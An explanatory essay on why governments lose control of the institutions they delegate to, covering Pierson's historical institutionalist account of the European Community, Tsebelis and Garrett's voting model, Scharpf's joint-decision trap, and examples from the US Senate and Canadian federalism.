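# Why governments lose control of the institutions they create: the historical institutionalist account

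## Delegation in the European Community and the dispute over who controls it

In 1957 six West European governments, each protective of its sovereignty, signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community and gave it an executive called the Commission and a Court of Justice. Today the Commission can sue a member government for breaking common rules, and the Court's judgments override conflicting national laws. Political scientists still disagree about how far the governments intended this and how much control they have kept.

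What the six did is called delegation, in which governments grant authority to an institution that then acts for them. Sometimes the institution does things its creators never wanted, or requires such things of them. If this difference lasts, it is a gap in control. Paul Pierson's *The Path to European Integration* (1994), a Harvard working paper, explained these gaps by looking at how institutions develop over decades, an approach known as historical institutionalism. It argued against the view, then dominant among American specialists, that Europe's governments ran the Community much as they would any other diplomatic arrangement. Most of the argument since has stayed with the Community because no other group of governments has delegated so much. The governments folded the Community into the European Union in stages between 1993 and 2009.

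### The institutions and their rules

National governments send their ministers to the Council to adopt legislation, with farm ministers meeting on farm policy, for example. Presidents and prime ministers meet separately as the European Council. Moravcsik (2018), the best-known defender of the view that governments remain in charge, describes the European Council in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* as the body that sets the Union's agenda and settles its hardest questions.

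Governments nominate the members of the Commission, but commissioners may not take instructions from their home governments. In most fields the Council cannot legislate until the Commission has made a proposal, so Commission officials choose which issues come up and in what form. They also convene the expert committees that work out technical regulation, which gives them a second, less visible source of influence.

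The Court of Justice interprets the treaties and the legislation, often because a national court has referred a question to it. Pierson noted several reasons why its judges can act more freely than ministers. The Council can leave a dispute unresolved for years, while judges have to decide the cases before them. A simple majority of judges is enough to reach a decision. And since the Court publishes neither votes nor dissents, no government can tell how the judge it nominated voted.

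Voters have elected the European Parliament directly since 1979. Its early role was mainly to give opinions, but it now has to approve most legislation alongside the Council. Moravcsik thinks the governments lost little influence as a result, because most of what the Parliament gained came from the Commission.

An ordinary law needs a Commission proposal, the Parliament's approval and, in most fields, a qualified majority in the Council. A qualified majority is now at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. A government that loses the vote must still apply the law. Ministers outvote one another less often than the treaties would suggest. According to Moravcsik, they usually keep bargaining until the reluctant governments can accept the text, partly because any government could be the reluctant one next time. Some fields, including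 taxation, still require unanimity.

Changing the treaties is much harder. Every government has to agree, and every state then has to ratify the change under its own constitution, through its parliament and in some cases a referendum. When Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, it could not take effect anywhere until they approved it in a second vote. Governments that dislike how the Court reads an ordinary law can try to amend that law, but if they dislike how it reads a treaty, a single government that is happy with the ruling can block the correction.

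### Principals, agents and slack

Political scientists describe delegation in terms borrowed from economists who study firms. A principal delegates authority to an agent. Here the member governments are the principals, and the Commission and the Court are their agents. Slack is the room an agent has to pursue its own aims before its principals can or will stop it. Much of this slack exists because agents know more than their principals about the work. For example, an official who has spent three years on workplace safety rules knows far more about what they require than the minister who approves them in an afternoon.

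Governments accept some slack because an agent without any would be of little use to them. Moravcsik distinguishes two kinds of problem that lead states to build institutions. When states only need to coordinate, for example on a technical standard, a common forum and reliable information are enough. Other bargains are prisoner's dilemmas, in which every state gains if all comply but each gains more by quietly cheating. They need someone to fill in the details and enforce them. As a result, governments may delegate the most authority in some of their most sensitive fields, such as agriculture and money.

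Pierson gave a further reason, that governments expect to lose office, which he took from Terry Moe, a scholar of American bureaucracy. Politicians who want a policy to survive under their opponents may have to put it beyond everyone's control, including their own.

Principals that delegate need some way to watch the agent. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress supervises agencies. Police patrols are routine inspections. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list examples such as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings, all of which take time and money even when nothing is wrong. Fire alarms are arrangements that let citizens and interest groups do the watching, so that legislators can wait until somebody complains. Europe has both kinds. Committees of national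 officials supervise the Commission as it fills in the details of legislation, a system known as "comitology", and a firm or union that dislikes what the Commission is doing can complain to its own government.

Fire-alarm oversight makes control hard to measure. As the political scientist Lisa Martin pointed out in work on the Community, agents who expect a reprimand will avoid provoking one, so governments that never intervene may be fully in control, or they may have lost control altogether. In both cases an outsider sees a busy Commission and quiet governments. Pierson complained, with some justice, that scholars can almost always start from an outcome and find a set of preferences that implies governments wanted it all along. Better evidence has to come from records of what governments wanted beforehand, or from cases in which they openly tried to stop the agent.

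### Two answers to the question of control

Pollack (1997), in *Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community*, asked whether the member states still dominate the Community or whether a runaway Commission and an activist Court are eroding that dominance. Two schools had long taken opposite sides on this question.

Intergovernmentalists hold that member governments direct integration and that the common institutions serve their purposes. In Moravcsik's version, governments first decide what they want, largely under pressure from domestic groups with a stake in the issue. They then bargain, and those who can best do without a deal get the better terms. Finally, they design institutions to hold one another to the deal. Early work in this school concentrated on the major treaty negotiations, such as those for the Treaty of Rome, the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht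 Treaty of 1992, and treated the years in between as a time when governments' agreements were carried out. By 2018 Moravcsik was applying the same reasoning to everyday legislation and informal rules. He has never claimed that governments foresee everything, and in 1993 he accepted that the Court had gone well beyond what most of them had expected or wanted. Pierson quoted this concession.

Neofunctionalists expect governments to lose control gradually. Ernst Haas founded the school with *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the Coal and Steel Community that the same six states had set up before the Treaty of Rome. He argued that integration in one field creates pressure for more in neighbouring fields, a process he called spillover. For example, when states share a market in coal, their different freight rates distort it. Interest groups start taking their demands to the common institutions,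 whose officials promote further integration and gain powers as it proceeds. But in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, kept his ministers away from Council meetings for months, and integration stalled. Haas later conceded that he had produced only a "pre-theory". His successors dropped the idea of a steady advance and concentrated on what the Commission and the Court manage to do independently.

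### The photograph and the moving picture

Pierson accepted much of the intergovernmentalist account. He wrote that governments acting together in the Council are still the central decision-makers, that they pursue their own interests, and that an intergovernmentalist description of any given moment will probably be right. He thought the neofunctionalists credited European officials with more independence than governments in such a strong position would plausibly allow, and had not explained why governments would allow it.

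He objected to studying the Community one moment at a time, and suggested that a photograph of it would give a different impression from a moving picture. At a single summit, national leaders bargain with each other and hardly anyone else seems important. Over forty years, the leaders continue to bargain, but they are increasingly surrounded by legislation, court rulings and private commitments that they did not choose and cannot easily undo.

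He illustrated the point with two older federations. The framers of the US constitution meant the Senate to protect the states, and had state legislatures choose its members. Senators gradually became independent of the legislatures, and when the Seventeenth Amendment let voters elect them in 1913, it largely confirmed a change that had already happened. Canada moved in the other direction. Its founders had watched the American Civil War and wanted a strong centre, but they left the provinces in sole charge of matters that seemed trivial and became very important once governments took on social policy and economic management. Canada is now the less centralised of the two countries. Two examples chosen to make a point can't establish how common such reversals are, but they do show that a founding design can be a poor guide to how an institution works a century later.

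In the 1996 journal article based on the working paper, Pierson argues that short time horizons, unintended consequences and changing preferences open gaps in control. In his account, the gaps then persist because decision rules resist change and people have adjusted to existing policy.

This places Pierson closer to neofunctionalism than to intergovernmentalism. He presented his account as a firmer foundation for neofunctionalism because it explains how gaps in government control arise and why governments do not simply close them. Moravcsik regards it as neofunctionalism restated. But Pierson differs from the neofunctionalists in arguing that an unforeseen link between two policies puts governments under pressure without determining how they will respond, so more integration is only one possible result. He acknowledged that nobody could test his account properly until someone had specified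 when politicians will take a short view and when unintended consequences will be widespread.

### Where historical institutionalism came from

The label "historical institutionalism" was only a few years old. Sven Steinmo, Kathleen Thelen and Frank Longstreth had helped to establish it with *Structuring Politics*, a 1992 essay collection, although scholars such as Theda Skocpol and Peter Hall had been writing this kind of comparative history of states and economic policies for longer. They all disliked what James March and Johan Olsen called historical efficiency, the assumption that institutions adapt quickly to present conditions, so analysts can ignore their origins.

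Historical institutionalists counter that assumption with path dependence, a process in which early steps make it harder to change course later. The idea comes largely from economists who studied technology, and their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout, manufacturers built machines for those typists, and eventually hardly anyone would have used a better layout. Pierson followed the economic historian Douglass North in extending the argument to institutions, which North defined as the rules of the game in a society.

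North worked in the rational choice tradition, which explains institutions by the calculations of people pursuing their interests, and Pierson acknowledged that he owed as much to that tradition as to the historical one. In *Same menu, seperate tables*, a 2000 survey of the field, Aspinwall and Schneider divide historical institutionalists into two groups. The first, in which they place Pierson, starts from rational actors and studies the unintended results of their actions. The second thinks that institutions gradually change what people want. The first group has much in common with rational choice scholars, who also assume that people act deliberately in the short run but tend to stop the analysis there.

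The two sides in the European dispute roughly agree on what governments are like, so evidence could settle their disagreement. Moravcsik calls the two approaches complementary, but he insists that intergovernmentalism is more basic, because nobody can say which past decisions constrain a government without knowing what that government wants now.

### Where the accounts part

The disagreements that evidence can reach are these:

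- Did governments foresee what they were creating? Intergovernmentalists expect treaty-makers to have weighed the risks to their autonomy and accepted them. Pierson expects to find negotiators with their eyes on the next election, and results that took them by surprise.
- Can governments reverse what they come to regret? Oliver Williamson, an economist of the firm, expected organisations to learn from unwelcome surprises and redesign themselves. Pierson doubted that this carries over to a body whose redesign takes unanimity. Moravcsik answers that governments have spent half a century reshaping Europe's institutions to suit themselves, and he admits one large exception, the euro.
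- Is leaving a real option? In 1994 Pierson called it "virtually unthinkable" for a member state. Britain left in 2020, so the claim cannot stand as he put it. A weaker claim, that leaving costs more the longer a state has been a member, might survive.
- Is Europe typical? Pierson himself thought it was not. The Community legislates on almost everything, from farm prices to car emissions, and he expected far more unintended consequences there than in an ordinary international organisation, because decisions in one field disturb so many others. By the same reasoning, governments might keep a much firmer hold on an institution with a single narrow task.

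## How governments lose control: short horizons, unintended consequences and changing preferences

Pierson arranged the causes of lost control differently in the two versions of his argument. The 1994 paper lists short time horizons, unintended consequences, changing preferences and sunk costs, then discusses the Commission and the Court as agents that exploit the freedom these causes give them. In the 1996 article, as summarised by Schäfer (2004) in *Beyond the Community Method*, a study of European employment policy, the agents' own actions are one of the four causes, and sunk costs are in a separate list of reasons why governments cannot close gaps in their control. The later arrangement is tidier because it separates how governments lose control from why they fail to recover it. The earlier one is more convincing on agents, since an ambitious Commission won't get far against governments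 that are watching it and able to act.

### Short time horizons

Politicians have to win elections, and voters mostly judge them on recent events. A leader who gives up some authority in exchange for a popular agreement gets the credit before the next election, while the loss may not matter until somebody else holds office. Pierson concluded that leaders discount distant losses heavily. He quoted a remark attributed to David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who called the US pension system's 2010 shortfall "some other guy's problem" and refused to use political capital on the system's long-term finances.

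Whether a leader accepts an agreement can depend on how heavily they discount the future, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government gains 10 now but loses authority worth 5 a year, starting in year 10 and continuing indefinitely. Let d be the yearly discount factor, the weight a leader gives to next year relative to this one. The loss in year t is then worth 5 × dᵗ today, and all the losses from year 10 onward add up to 5 × d¹⁰ ÷ (1 − d). A leader with a factor of 0.8 values them at about 2.7 and accepts the agreement, while a leader with a factor of 0.97 values them at about 123 and refuses. The losses equal the gain of 10 when the factor is roughly 0.87, so leaders with a higher factor refuse.

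A factor of 0.8 can describe a leader who is short-sighted by temperament, but also one who cares about next year as much as this year, has a one-in-five chance of leaving office each year, and has no interest in what happens afterwards. The delay matters too, because if the same costs began next year, even the impatient leader would value them at 20 and refuse. So the argument can explain why a government accepts losses of authority that arrive late, but not why it would accept a large immediate loss.

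If leaders do reason like this, an institution's long-term effects will often be by-products of what its makers did for other reasons. Pierson's example is Henry Clay, who introduced the committee system of the US House of Representatives and was its Speaker for most of the period from 1811 to 1825. According to the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, Clay and his supporters wanted the committees for their immediate political goals, and Clay could hardly have anticipated the lasting effects, let alone wanted them. The committees are now a central part of American government, but explaining their origin by what they do today would wrongly assume that Clay planned it.

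That makes Clay a good example against explaining institutions by their present uses, but a weak one for short horizons, because a leader can only discount consequences he foresees. If Clay could not foresee what the committees would become, even a very patient politician might have made the same choice. To show that discounting mattered, a historian would need evidence that leaders understood a warning and set it aside because the trouble was too far off. Stockman's remark is evidence of that kind, though it concerns pensions, not authority.

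Pierson mostly inferred short horizons from the logic of elections and did not demonstrate them. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) conceded that political scientists knew relatively little about how far ahead different political actors look. He also allowed exceptions for issues that voters already care about and for politicians with little to fear at the polls. Congress's repair of the pension system in 1983, when its main fund was months from running out, fits the first exception. But the exceptions are so broad that it is hard to say what behaviour would refute the rule.

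A leader who put an election at risk to avoid a later loss of authority would be a good counterexample, and de Gaulle comes close. He boycotted the Council in 1965 partly to stop a move to majority voting, and he continued the boycott through a presidential election campaign in which French farm leaders urged their members to vote against him. The move was due the following January, so the loss would have come soon, but its main effects would have been spread over many years.

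The electoral argument also applies poorly to people who never stand for election. Civil servants do much of the detailed work on European agreements, and their ministries continue when ministers leave. Pierson acknowledged that independent central banks may lengthen time horizons in politics. He thought interest groups might too, if they can use votes or campaign contributions to make politicians care about the distant future, but he doubted that this works nearly as well as capital markets do for firms.

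The single currency was agreed at Maastricht in 1991. Schäfer describes how a small circle of finance ministers and central bankers worked out its framework in specialist committees, where they concentrated on keeping prices stable. These officials do not seem to have been thinking only of the next election, but they were not guarding national authority either. They came to agree that an independent central bank on the German model should control monetary policy, out of the reach of elected governments. Long horizons protect a government's authority only if the people making decisions value that authority, and specialists may care more about their own field.

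### Unintended consequences

Even leaders who cared about the distant future would often misjudge it. Pierson used the term "issue density" for the Community's mass of connected policy fields, and he thought it led to surprises in two ways.

The number of fields overloads governments, because each one adds decisions that someone in every capital has to check. Governments go through a new treaty with great care, but they cannot give the same attention to the mass of detailed measures that follow, so they leave much of it to experts. Pierson cites Gary Marks's study of the structural funds, the Community's grants to poorer regions. The Commission managed the process and knew it in more detail than the governments did, and it gained influence over the funds that the British government had not anticipated. The Court's caseload, which gives some idea of the volume, rose from 34 new cases in 1968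 to 280 in 1980 and 553 in 1992.

The connections between fields are a separate problem, and their number grows faster than the number of fields. Five fields can form 10 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Most of these pairs will never cause trouble, but nobody can examine them all in advance. Pierson cited Kathleen McNamara's work on a pair that did cause trouble, farm prices and currencies. The Community set common farm prices in a common unit of account, which worked as long as exchange rates did not change. When France devalued the franc in 1969, those prices should have risen in francs, making food more expensive for French shoppers. The French government held its prices down for a time, and the Community had to tax French farm exports at the border and subsidise imports so that traders could not exploit the difference. Payments of this kind spread to other currencies and lasted until the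 early 1990s, so the single farm market that ministers had set out to create had a system of border charges inside it.

Even an institution with only one field will touch others that governments have kept for themselves.

These surprises reduce governments' control on average only if they are large and weaken governments more often than they strengthen them. Pierson rejected the comparison with random noise because a single surprise can be very large and early ones can affect everything that comes later. This is plausible, but he offered no count of surprises in either direction. Cortell and Peterson (2001), in *Limiting the Unintended Consequences of Institutional Change*, used two case studies to argue that a reform's wider institutional setting affects how likely unintended results are. That agrees with Pierson's emphasis on density, though two cases can't show how common such results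 are.

Pierson's argument would also be weaker if governments learned from their mistakes. In *The Limits of Design* (2011, first published in 2000), he accepted that an institution's effects may explain its existence if conditions were favourable when people designed it, or if learning or competition has since corrected mistakes in the design. He thought such correction was rare in politics. Governments have no measure of whether a policy works that is comparable to a firm's profits, and people tend to filter out evidence that contradicts what they already believe.

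Schäfer gives some reason to think that governments learn more than this. When they took up employment policy in the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, they avoided binding law and chose a procedure, later named the open method of coordination, in which they agree on guidelines and compare their progress. This procedure delegates hardly any authority to the Commission or the Court. On Schäfer's reading, governments had learned from experience which instruments reduce their control. Pierson had already noticed that at Maastricht they put tighter limits on the common institutions in new fields. So a government may be unable to reverse an unexpected consequence in one field and still avoid the next one elsewhere, which makes a steady accumulation of gaps in control less likely than Pierson's account suggests.

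Pierson wrote of results that are "unanticipated and/or undesired", but only the undesired ones open a gap in control. Governments may welcome a result they never planned, or dislike one they expected and accepted in order to reach an agreement. Showing a gap therefore takes evidence of what governments wanted once the result had appeared, as well as what they foresaw.

### Canada and drift away from the centre

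In Pierson's Canadian example, the centre unexpectedly lost power, though the founders' intentions were more mixed than he suggested. Simeon (2003), in *Federalism and Decentralization in Canada*, describes the federation as an act of nation building that was also meant to give the provinces substantial autonomy. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, scored six federations at ten-year intervals from their foundation to 2010. They covered 22 policy fields and five fiscal categories, on a scale from 1 (the centre has sole control) to 7 (the provinces or states do). Canada began considerably more centralised than the United States or Switzerland. Its later policy changes were evenly split between centralising and decentralising, and overall it became slightly less centralised. In the United States, 89 percent of the changes in legislative power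 favoured the centre. By 2010 the other five federations scored around 3 for legislation, and Canada was a full point less centralised.

Pierson was right that the two countries had changed places, but most of the change happened in the United States. The scores may understate his case because they measure who controls a field, not how much the field matters. A province that once supervised a few poorhouses and now runs a large welfare system could get the same score in both periods.

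Pierson's explanation, that the policy fields controlled by the provinces grew in importance, looks less secure. Lecours (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Canada, 1867–2010*, finds that court decisions helped shape the country's path early on, but he gives most weight to the centralised starting point and to Canada's territorial diversity, above all nationalism in Quebec. He also finds that social welfare, one of the fields on which Pierson relies, has become more centralised in recent decades.

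The founding rules predicted very little about how much autonomy provinces and states would keep. Dardanelli and colleagues found that, contrary to what many scholars expected, provinces and states did not keep more autonomy where the constitution gives them the residual powers, meaning those it does not assign to anyone. Canada's provinces kept their autonomy without these powers, while the American and Australian states and the Swiss cantons lost much of theirs despite having them. This supports the claim that institutions outgrow their designs, and it suggests that scholars of drift should not assume power will always move to the centre.

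### Changes of government

A government can also lose control by inheriting commitments it would never have made. Each new government in a member state takes over the *acquis communautaire*, the accumulated body of Community law and practice. It can repeal its predecessor's domestic laws if it has the votes at home, but it cannot repeal European laws by itself. Britain and Denmark obtained opt-outs from the single currency, but Pierson pointed out that opt-outs apply only to new treaty obligations, not to those that earlier governments accepted. Sometimes new governments instead make active use of an old provision that their predecessors ignored, as they did in the 1970s with the treaty's article on equal pay.

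This explanation depends on parties wanting different things from Europe. If national positions mainly followed lasting economic interests, elections would make little difference. Schäfer looked at which parties were in power. In 1991 the left governed only two of the twelve member states, and the governments at Maastricht agreed on an independent central bank committed to stable prices and binding limits on national deficits. Between 1997 and 2001 social democrats were in the majority. They inherited the bank and the deficit limits, and the employment policy they added only modestly supplemented both. Party alone cannot explain the outcome, since France was one of the two countries with a left-wing government in 1991 and actively supported further integration. Schäfer also gives weight to German unification and the agreement among experts.

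It is also difficult to tell whether the social democrats chose a weak employment policy because the earlier rules prevented a stronger one or because they didn't want one. Pan (2015), in *Crises and opportunities*, quotes Thomas Koelble's complaint that historical institutionalism in general leaves it unclear whether people's intentions or institutional constraints produce the outcome. Records of what the social democrats would have done without those rules would help to settle the question.

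Whether governments have lost control also depends on whose wishes count. Schäfer reports that the centre-right parties of 1991 saw the single currency as a chance to discipline their successors. If so, those governments got what they wanted, and they intended later ones to be frustrated. There is a gap in control in 1998 if "the governments" means those in office that year, but an intergovernmentalist could reply that the governments of 1991 were exercising control very effectively.

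Short horizons make deliberate binding of this kind hard to explain, because a leader who cares nothing about the years after leaving office has little reason to constrain later governments. Pierson saw the problem and suggested that interest groups worry more than politicians about what future governments will do. If he is right, the interest groups behind a treaty could have long horizons even when the leaders who sign it do not. To explain a particular clause, a historian therefore has to find out whether the groups or the leaders shaped it.

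### Agents with aims of their own

When governments set up an agency, they create a political actor with its own interests, and with expertise and delegated authority that it can use to pursue them. Pierson took this point from Terry Moe. If ministers leave a clause vague to get through a difficult summit, officials or judges will later decide what it means. If ministers are too busy to follow a technical file, the officials who do follow it will shape the result.

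Pierson described the Commission, the Court and the Parliament as always looking for ways to increase their powers. That is also an assumption, and some agencies may not want more power. His account would be weaker if agents never went further than governments were happy for them to go. In their comparison of federations, Dardanelli and colleagues found strong support for the idea that judges' preferences affect how centralised a federation becomes, particularly in Australia, Canada and the United States, where the courts changed their view of the federal balance at different times. But they add that judges seldom stray far from mainstream opinion or from what most elected politicians want, so it remains uncertain how much the judges changed on their own.

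The US Senate shows what an agent can do with slack its creators left on purpose. At the 1787 Philadelphia convention, George Mason argued that the states needed a "power of self-defense" against the national government. The American Interest's *A Short History of a Big Mistake* (2006) recounts how the delegates then voted nine states to two to let state legislatures choose the senators. The delegates were thinking carefully about the long term, so short horizons cannot explain what happened next.

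They left out a means of control. Under the Articles of Confederation, the previous constitution, states could recall their delegates, who served short terms and voted as a unit. The Center for the Study of Federalism points out that the new constitution dropped all three arrangements. Legislatures had to rely on instructing their senators, a practice that rested on custom. In the 1850s, according to teaching material from Oxford University Press, Tennessee's legislature instructed its senators to vote to admit Kansas as a slave state, in a resolution that targeted Senator John Bell by name. Bell opposed the measure, and in 1858 he explained the limits of the doctrine of instruction in the Senate.

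The practice died out after the Civil War. *The Constitutional Life of Legislative Instructions in America*, a note in the *New York University Law Review*, attributes this partly to senators' six-year terms and the increasingly rapid turnover in state legislatures. A senator could easily outlast the majority that had elected him, which is another form of the problem of changing governments. The other cause was the war. Southern Democrats had used instructions to drive their Whig opponents out of the Senate, and the practice became associated with the defeated South. This history supports Pierson's claim that senators were free of their legislatures well before the Seventeenth Amendment, but gives less support to his account of senators gradually freeing themselves.

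It is also unclear whether the result was a defeat for the states. Riker (1955), in *The Senate and American Federalism*, which Pierson cited for the example, argued that the constitution of 1787 had subordinated the member governments and created a nation. If so, some loosening of their hold on senators was to be expected. The amendment needed the approval of three quarters of the states, whose legislatures voted to give up their own right to choose senators. A legislature that wanted a firmer hold would also have needed a constitutional amendment, which by the usual route requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

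## Why lost control is hard to recover: unanimity, vetoes and sunk costs

European governments are better placed to recover control than the American state legislatures were, because neither the Commission nor the Court votes on changes to the treaties. But the governments must all agree to a change, and if the Commission or the Court knows where they disagree, it can work out which of its decisions they will be unable to reverse.

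### Seven governments on a line

Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, use a simple model of this in which seven governments stand on a line from 1, which wants the least integration, to 7, which wants the most. Each prefers policies closer to its own position. The agent, either the Commission or the Court, moves first by deciding how to apply existing legislation. The governments then let the result stand or, if enough of them agree, replace it with new legislation. They choose the commissioners and judges but cannot dismiss them over a decision they dislike.

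How far the agent can go depends on the voting rule:

- Under unanimity, any policy from 1 to 7 is safe, because moving it in either direction would make at least one government worse off. An agent that wants more integration than any government can set policy just short of 7.
- If five of the seven can pass legislation, which is roughly the Community's qualified majority, only policies from 3 to 5 are safe. Governments 1 to 5 would all vote to pull a policy at 6 back to 5.
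- Under simple majority only 4 is safe, since four governments prefer it to anything lower and four prefer it to anything higher.

Suppose the founding governments agreed on a policy at 3 on a scale, and the agent has since moved it to 6.9. Each government prefers whichever point is nearer its own position, so only those below the midpoint, 4.95, want the original bargain back.

| Government | Distance from 3 | Distance from 6.9 | Gain from going back |
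|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.1 | −3.9 |

Governments 1 to 4 want to move policy back from 6.9 to 3. Under unanimity, any one of the other three can stop them, and government 7 will block even a small step back. A five-sevenths rule would allow a partial return. Moving back to 3 would still have only four supporters, because government 5 is slightly better off at 6.9. But government 5 would accept anything between 3.1 and 6.9, so a compromise at 4 would pass. An agent that foresaw this would have gone no further than 5.

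Under unanimity, then, the further apart the governments' positions are, the more room the agent has. If all seven stood between 3 and 4, the agent could not go past 4. A new member gives the agent more room only if its views are more extreme than those of the existing members.

Some of the model's assumptions make governments look stronger than they are. Tsebelis and Garrett assume that governments can easily find out what the agent is doing and pass a law in response. They acknowledge that a conference to revise the treaties takes time and money, which gives the Court more freedom than the model implies. They also assume that all disagreement runs along one line. The result for simple majority depends on this assumption and can fail when governments disagree about two things at once.

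The basic model also leaves out the Commission's role in legislation. Pierson counted its monopoly on proposals as another obstacle to reversal, since governments that want to correct the Commission may need the Commission to propose the correction. Tsebelis and Garrett see no such obstacle, because the Council can request a proposal. Under the current treaties, however, the Commission may refuse the request if it gives its reasons, so Pierson's argument is stronger on this point.

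Tsebelis and Garrett argue that governments would struggle to limit the agent's discretion in advance, because they would have to agree on the limits under the same voting rule, and governments divided over a policy will probably divide over the limits too. Between 1987 and 1995, 80 percent of Community legislation provided for no committee of national officials to supervise the Commission, and in roughly 40 percent of the rest the committee could only give advice. For nearly nine tenths of legislation, the only effective check was to pass another law. Governments could also refuse to pass any legislation that the Commission might distort, but Tsebelis and Garrett think this would be an overreaction, partly because laws usually outlast the officials who apply them. It would also do nothing about existing laws.

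If the model is right, the agents' freedom should change with the legislative rules, and Tsebelis and Garrett divide the Community's history accordingly. Until 1987 governments mostly let one another veto legislation. The Commission had wide discretion in applying laws but few new laws to apply, so integration advanced mainly through the Court's reading of the treaty. The Single European Act then brought more majority voting, which made corrections easier and narrowed both agents' discretion over ordinary legislation, although the Commission had far more laws to carry out. When the Parliament later gained the power to block laws, corrections became harder again and discretion widened.

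Throughout these changes, governments could correct the Court's interpretation of the treaties only if they all agreed. Tsebelis and Garrett believe that governments generally understood such effects when they signed, but their model does not depend on this.

### The joint-decision trap

Governments can also lose control of a policy without an ambitious agent. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf began *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) with programmes that West Germany's federal government ran jointly with the states. Nearly all the states had to agree to any change. He found the same structure in the European Community's farm policy.

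France had a large, productive farm sector and wanted to sell food in Germany. German farmers feared the competition unless prices stayed high. The governments satisfied both countries by opening the market and guaranteeing prices close to the German level, far above world prices. The Community bought any produce that farmers could not sell at the guaranteed price, so farmers produced more. Subsidies rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, when the farm policy took 65 percent of Community spending. All the governments had badly underestimated this growth, and by the time they noticed it, any government that still preferred the policy could block a change.

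Even the governments that paid the most did little to stop the spending. Farm ministers had no reason to economise, since the money came from a common budget, not their own ministries. West Germany was the largest contributor, but it had accepted the farm policy in return for an open market for its industrial exports and had demanded the high prices itself.

Scharpf defines a joint-decision trap as an arrangement that tends to produce worse policies than a single government with similar resources could, but that still serves everyone with the power to change it better than any small change would. Escaping it would take a large reform in which many or all participants accepted short-term losses.

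Governments that want to go back could in principle pay the others to agree. In the illustration with seven governments, four would gain 13.6 in total from going back and the other three would lose 6.1. If these gains and losses were sums of money, the four could compensate the three and still be better off. Scharpf knew that governments often buy consent with side payments and package deals, but gave reasons why this can fail. Nobody can put a price on some losses, such as a loss of sovereignty, and others are too uncertain to compensate. In hard times there may be no gain to share, only losses that each government tries to push onto the rest. And a government that thinks its overall share is unfair may hold up a good proposal to get a better one.

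The trap is also hard to escape because governments would have to agree unanimously to give up unanimity. Scharpf observed that the governments most sceptical of integration were more willing to compromise on a policy than on their veto. He had seen something similar in Germany, where the states repeatedly agreed to wider federal responsibilities during the 1970s but gained more control over how the federal government used them in return. The federal government's share of total revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983, though its duties were not reduced.

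In 1988 Scharpf thought that national governments had an "iron grip" on the Community, whereas Pierson describes them losing ground to European officials. Scharpf's governments could each block a change but could not agree to make one. That collective failure is enough for Pierson's argument, because a policy that twelve governments cannot change is out of their control even if every one of them can veto changes to it.

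Scharpf expected the farm policy to survive in a distorted form, and thought it less likely that governments would reorganise it. In 1992 they did reorganise it, cutting guaranteed cereal prices by about a third. They acted under pressure from the United States in world trade talks, the sort of external pressure he had allowed for. The governments escaped the trap after about a quarter of a century by compensating farmers with direct payments.

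Scharpf had also expected the majority voting introduced by the Single European Act to make little practical difference. In *Community and Autonomy in the European Union* (2010), a collection of his essays, he admitted with some embarrassment that he had failed to foresee the wave of legislation that created the single market. In *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), he had judged his original analysis basically valid but simplified, and said it needed a companion account of what the Court and the European Central Bank do without asking governments.

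That companion account brings Scharpf much closer to Pierson. Within a national system, a parliamentary majority can usually pass a new law when judges have misread an old one. Scharpf pointed out that no such majority can overrule the Court of Justice when it interprets a treaty. Governments that want to respond must therefore first escape the joint-decision trap, which does not constrain the Court.

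Later research has concentrated on how governments escape decision traps. A *Book Review* of *The EU's Decision Traps*, a 2011 collection edited by Gerda Falkner, lists three common ways: watering a proposal down, bringing in other arenas, and taking decisions in sequence. In his chapter, Scharpf defended the model but accepted that the Court and the Commission act strategically. For example, the Commission might warn a reluctant government that a lawsuit could leave it worse off than the proposal would. He also conceded that he could not reliably infer what governments want from their economic and institutional interests. Kudrna and Müller (2017) add a "global exit", in which rule-making in international bodies changes the bargaining inside the Union, using accounting standards as their example. Most of these exits help governments adopt new measures. They are less useful to a government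 that wants an old power back, because the agent may be among its opponents.

### What happens if nobody agrees

Scharpf thought theorists of unanimity had neglected the default, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree, and he credited Elinor Ostrom with drawing attention to it. If governments fail to agree before a common policy exists, each remains free to act alone, so a reluctant government can stay out or ask for compensation. Once the policy exists, it stays in place unless they agree to change it, and this favors whoever likes it best. Where Community law has displaced national law, a dissatisfied government cannot even deal with the problem by itself.

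The seven governments illustrate this too. Suppose that for each of them, having no common policy would be as bad as a policy at −2 on the line. All seven were then right to accept the founders' policy at 3. If that policy has an end date and lapses unless all seven renew it, governments 1 and 2 can refuse to renew it at 6.9, because they would rather have no policy. They can hold out until the others agree to lower it, and government 1 will insist on something below 4. The voting rule is still unanimity and no government's views have changed, but government 1 now has the most powerful veto instead of government 7. However, the seven may fail to agree in time and lose a policy that all of them would have been glad to keep at 3.

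Pollack (2008), in *The New Institutionalisms and European Integration*, compares the structural funds for poorer regions with the farm policy. Governments have reformed the funds more readily, even though the funds look like likely candidates for a joint-decision trap because they distribute money and require unanimous agreement. The funds expire unless governments renew them at set intervals, while the farm policy continues by default. The comparison fits Scharpf's theory but does not isolate the effect of the default, because, as Pollack notes, countries and their citizens also depend on the funds very unevenly.

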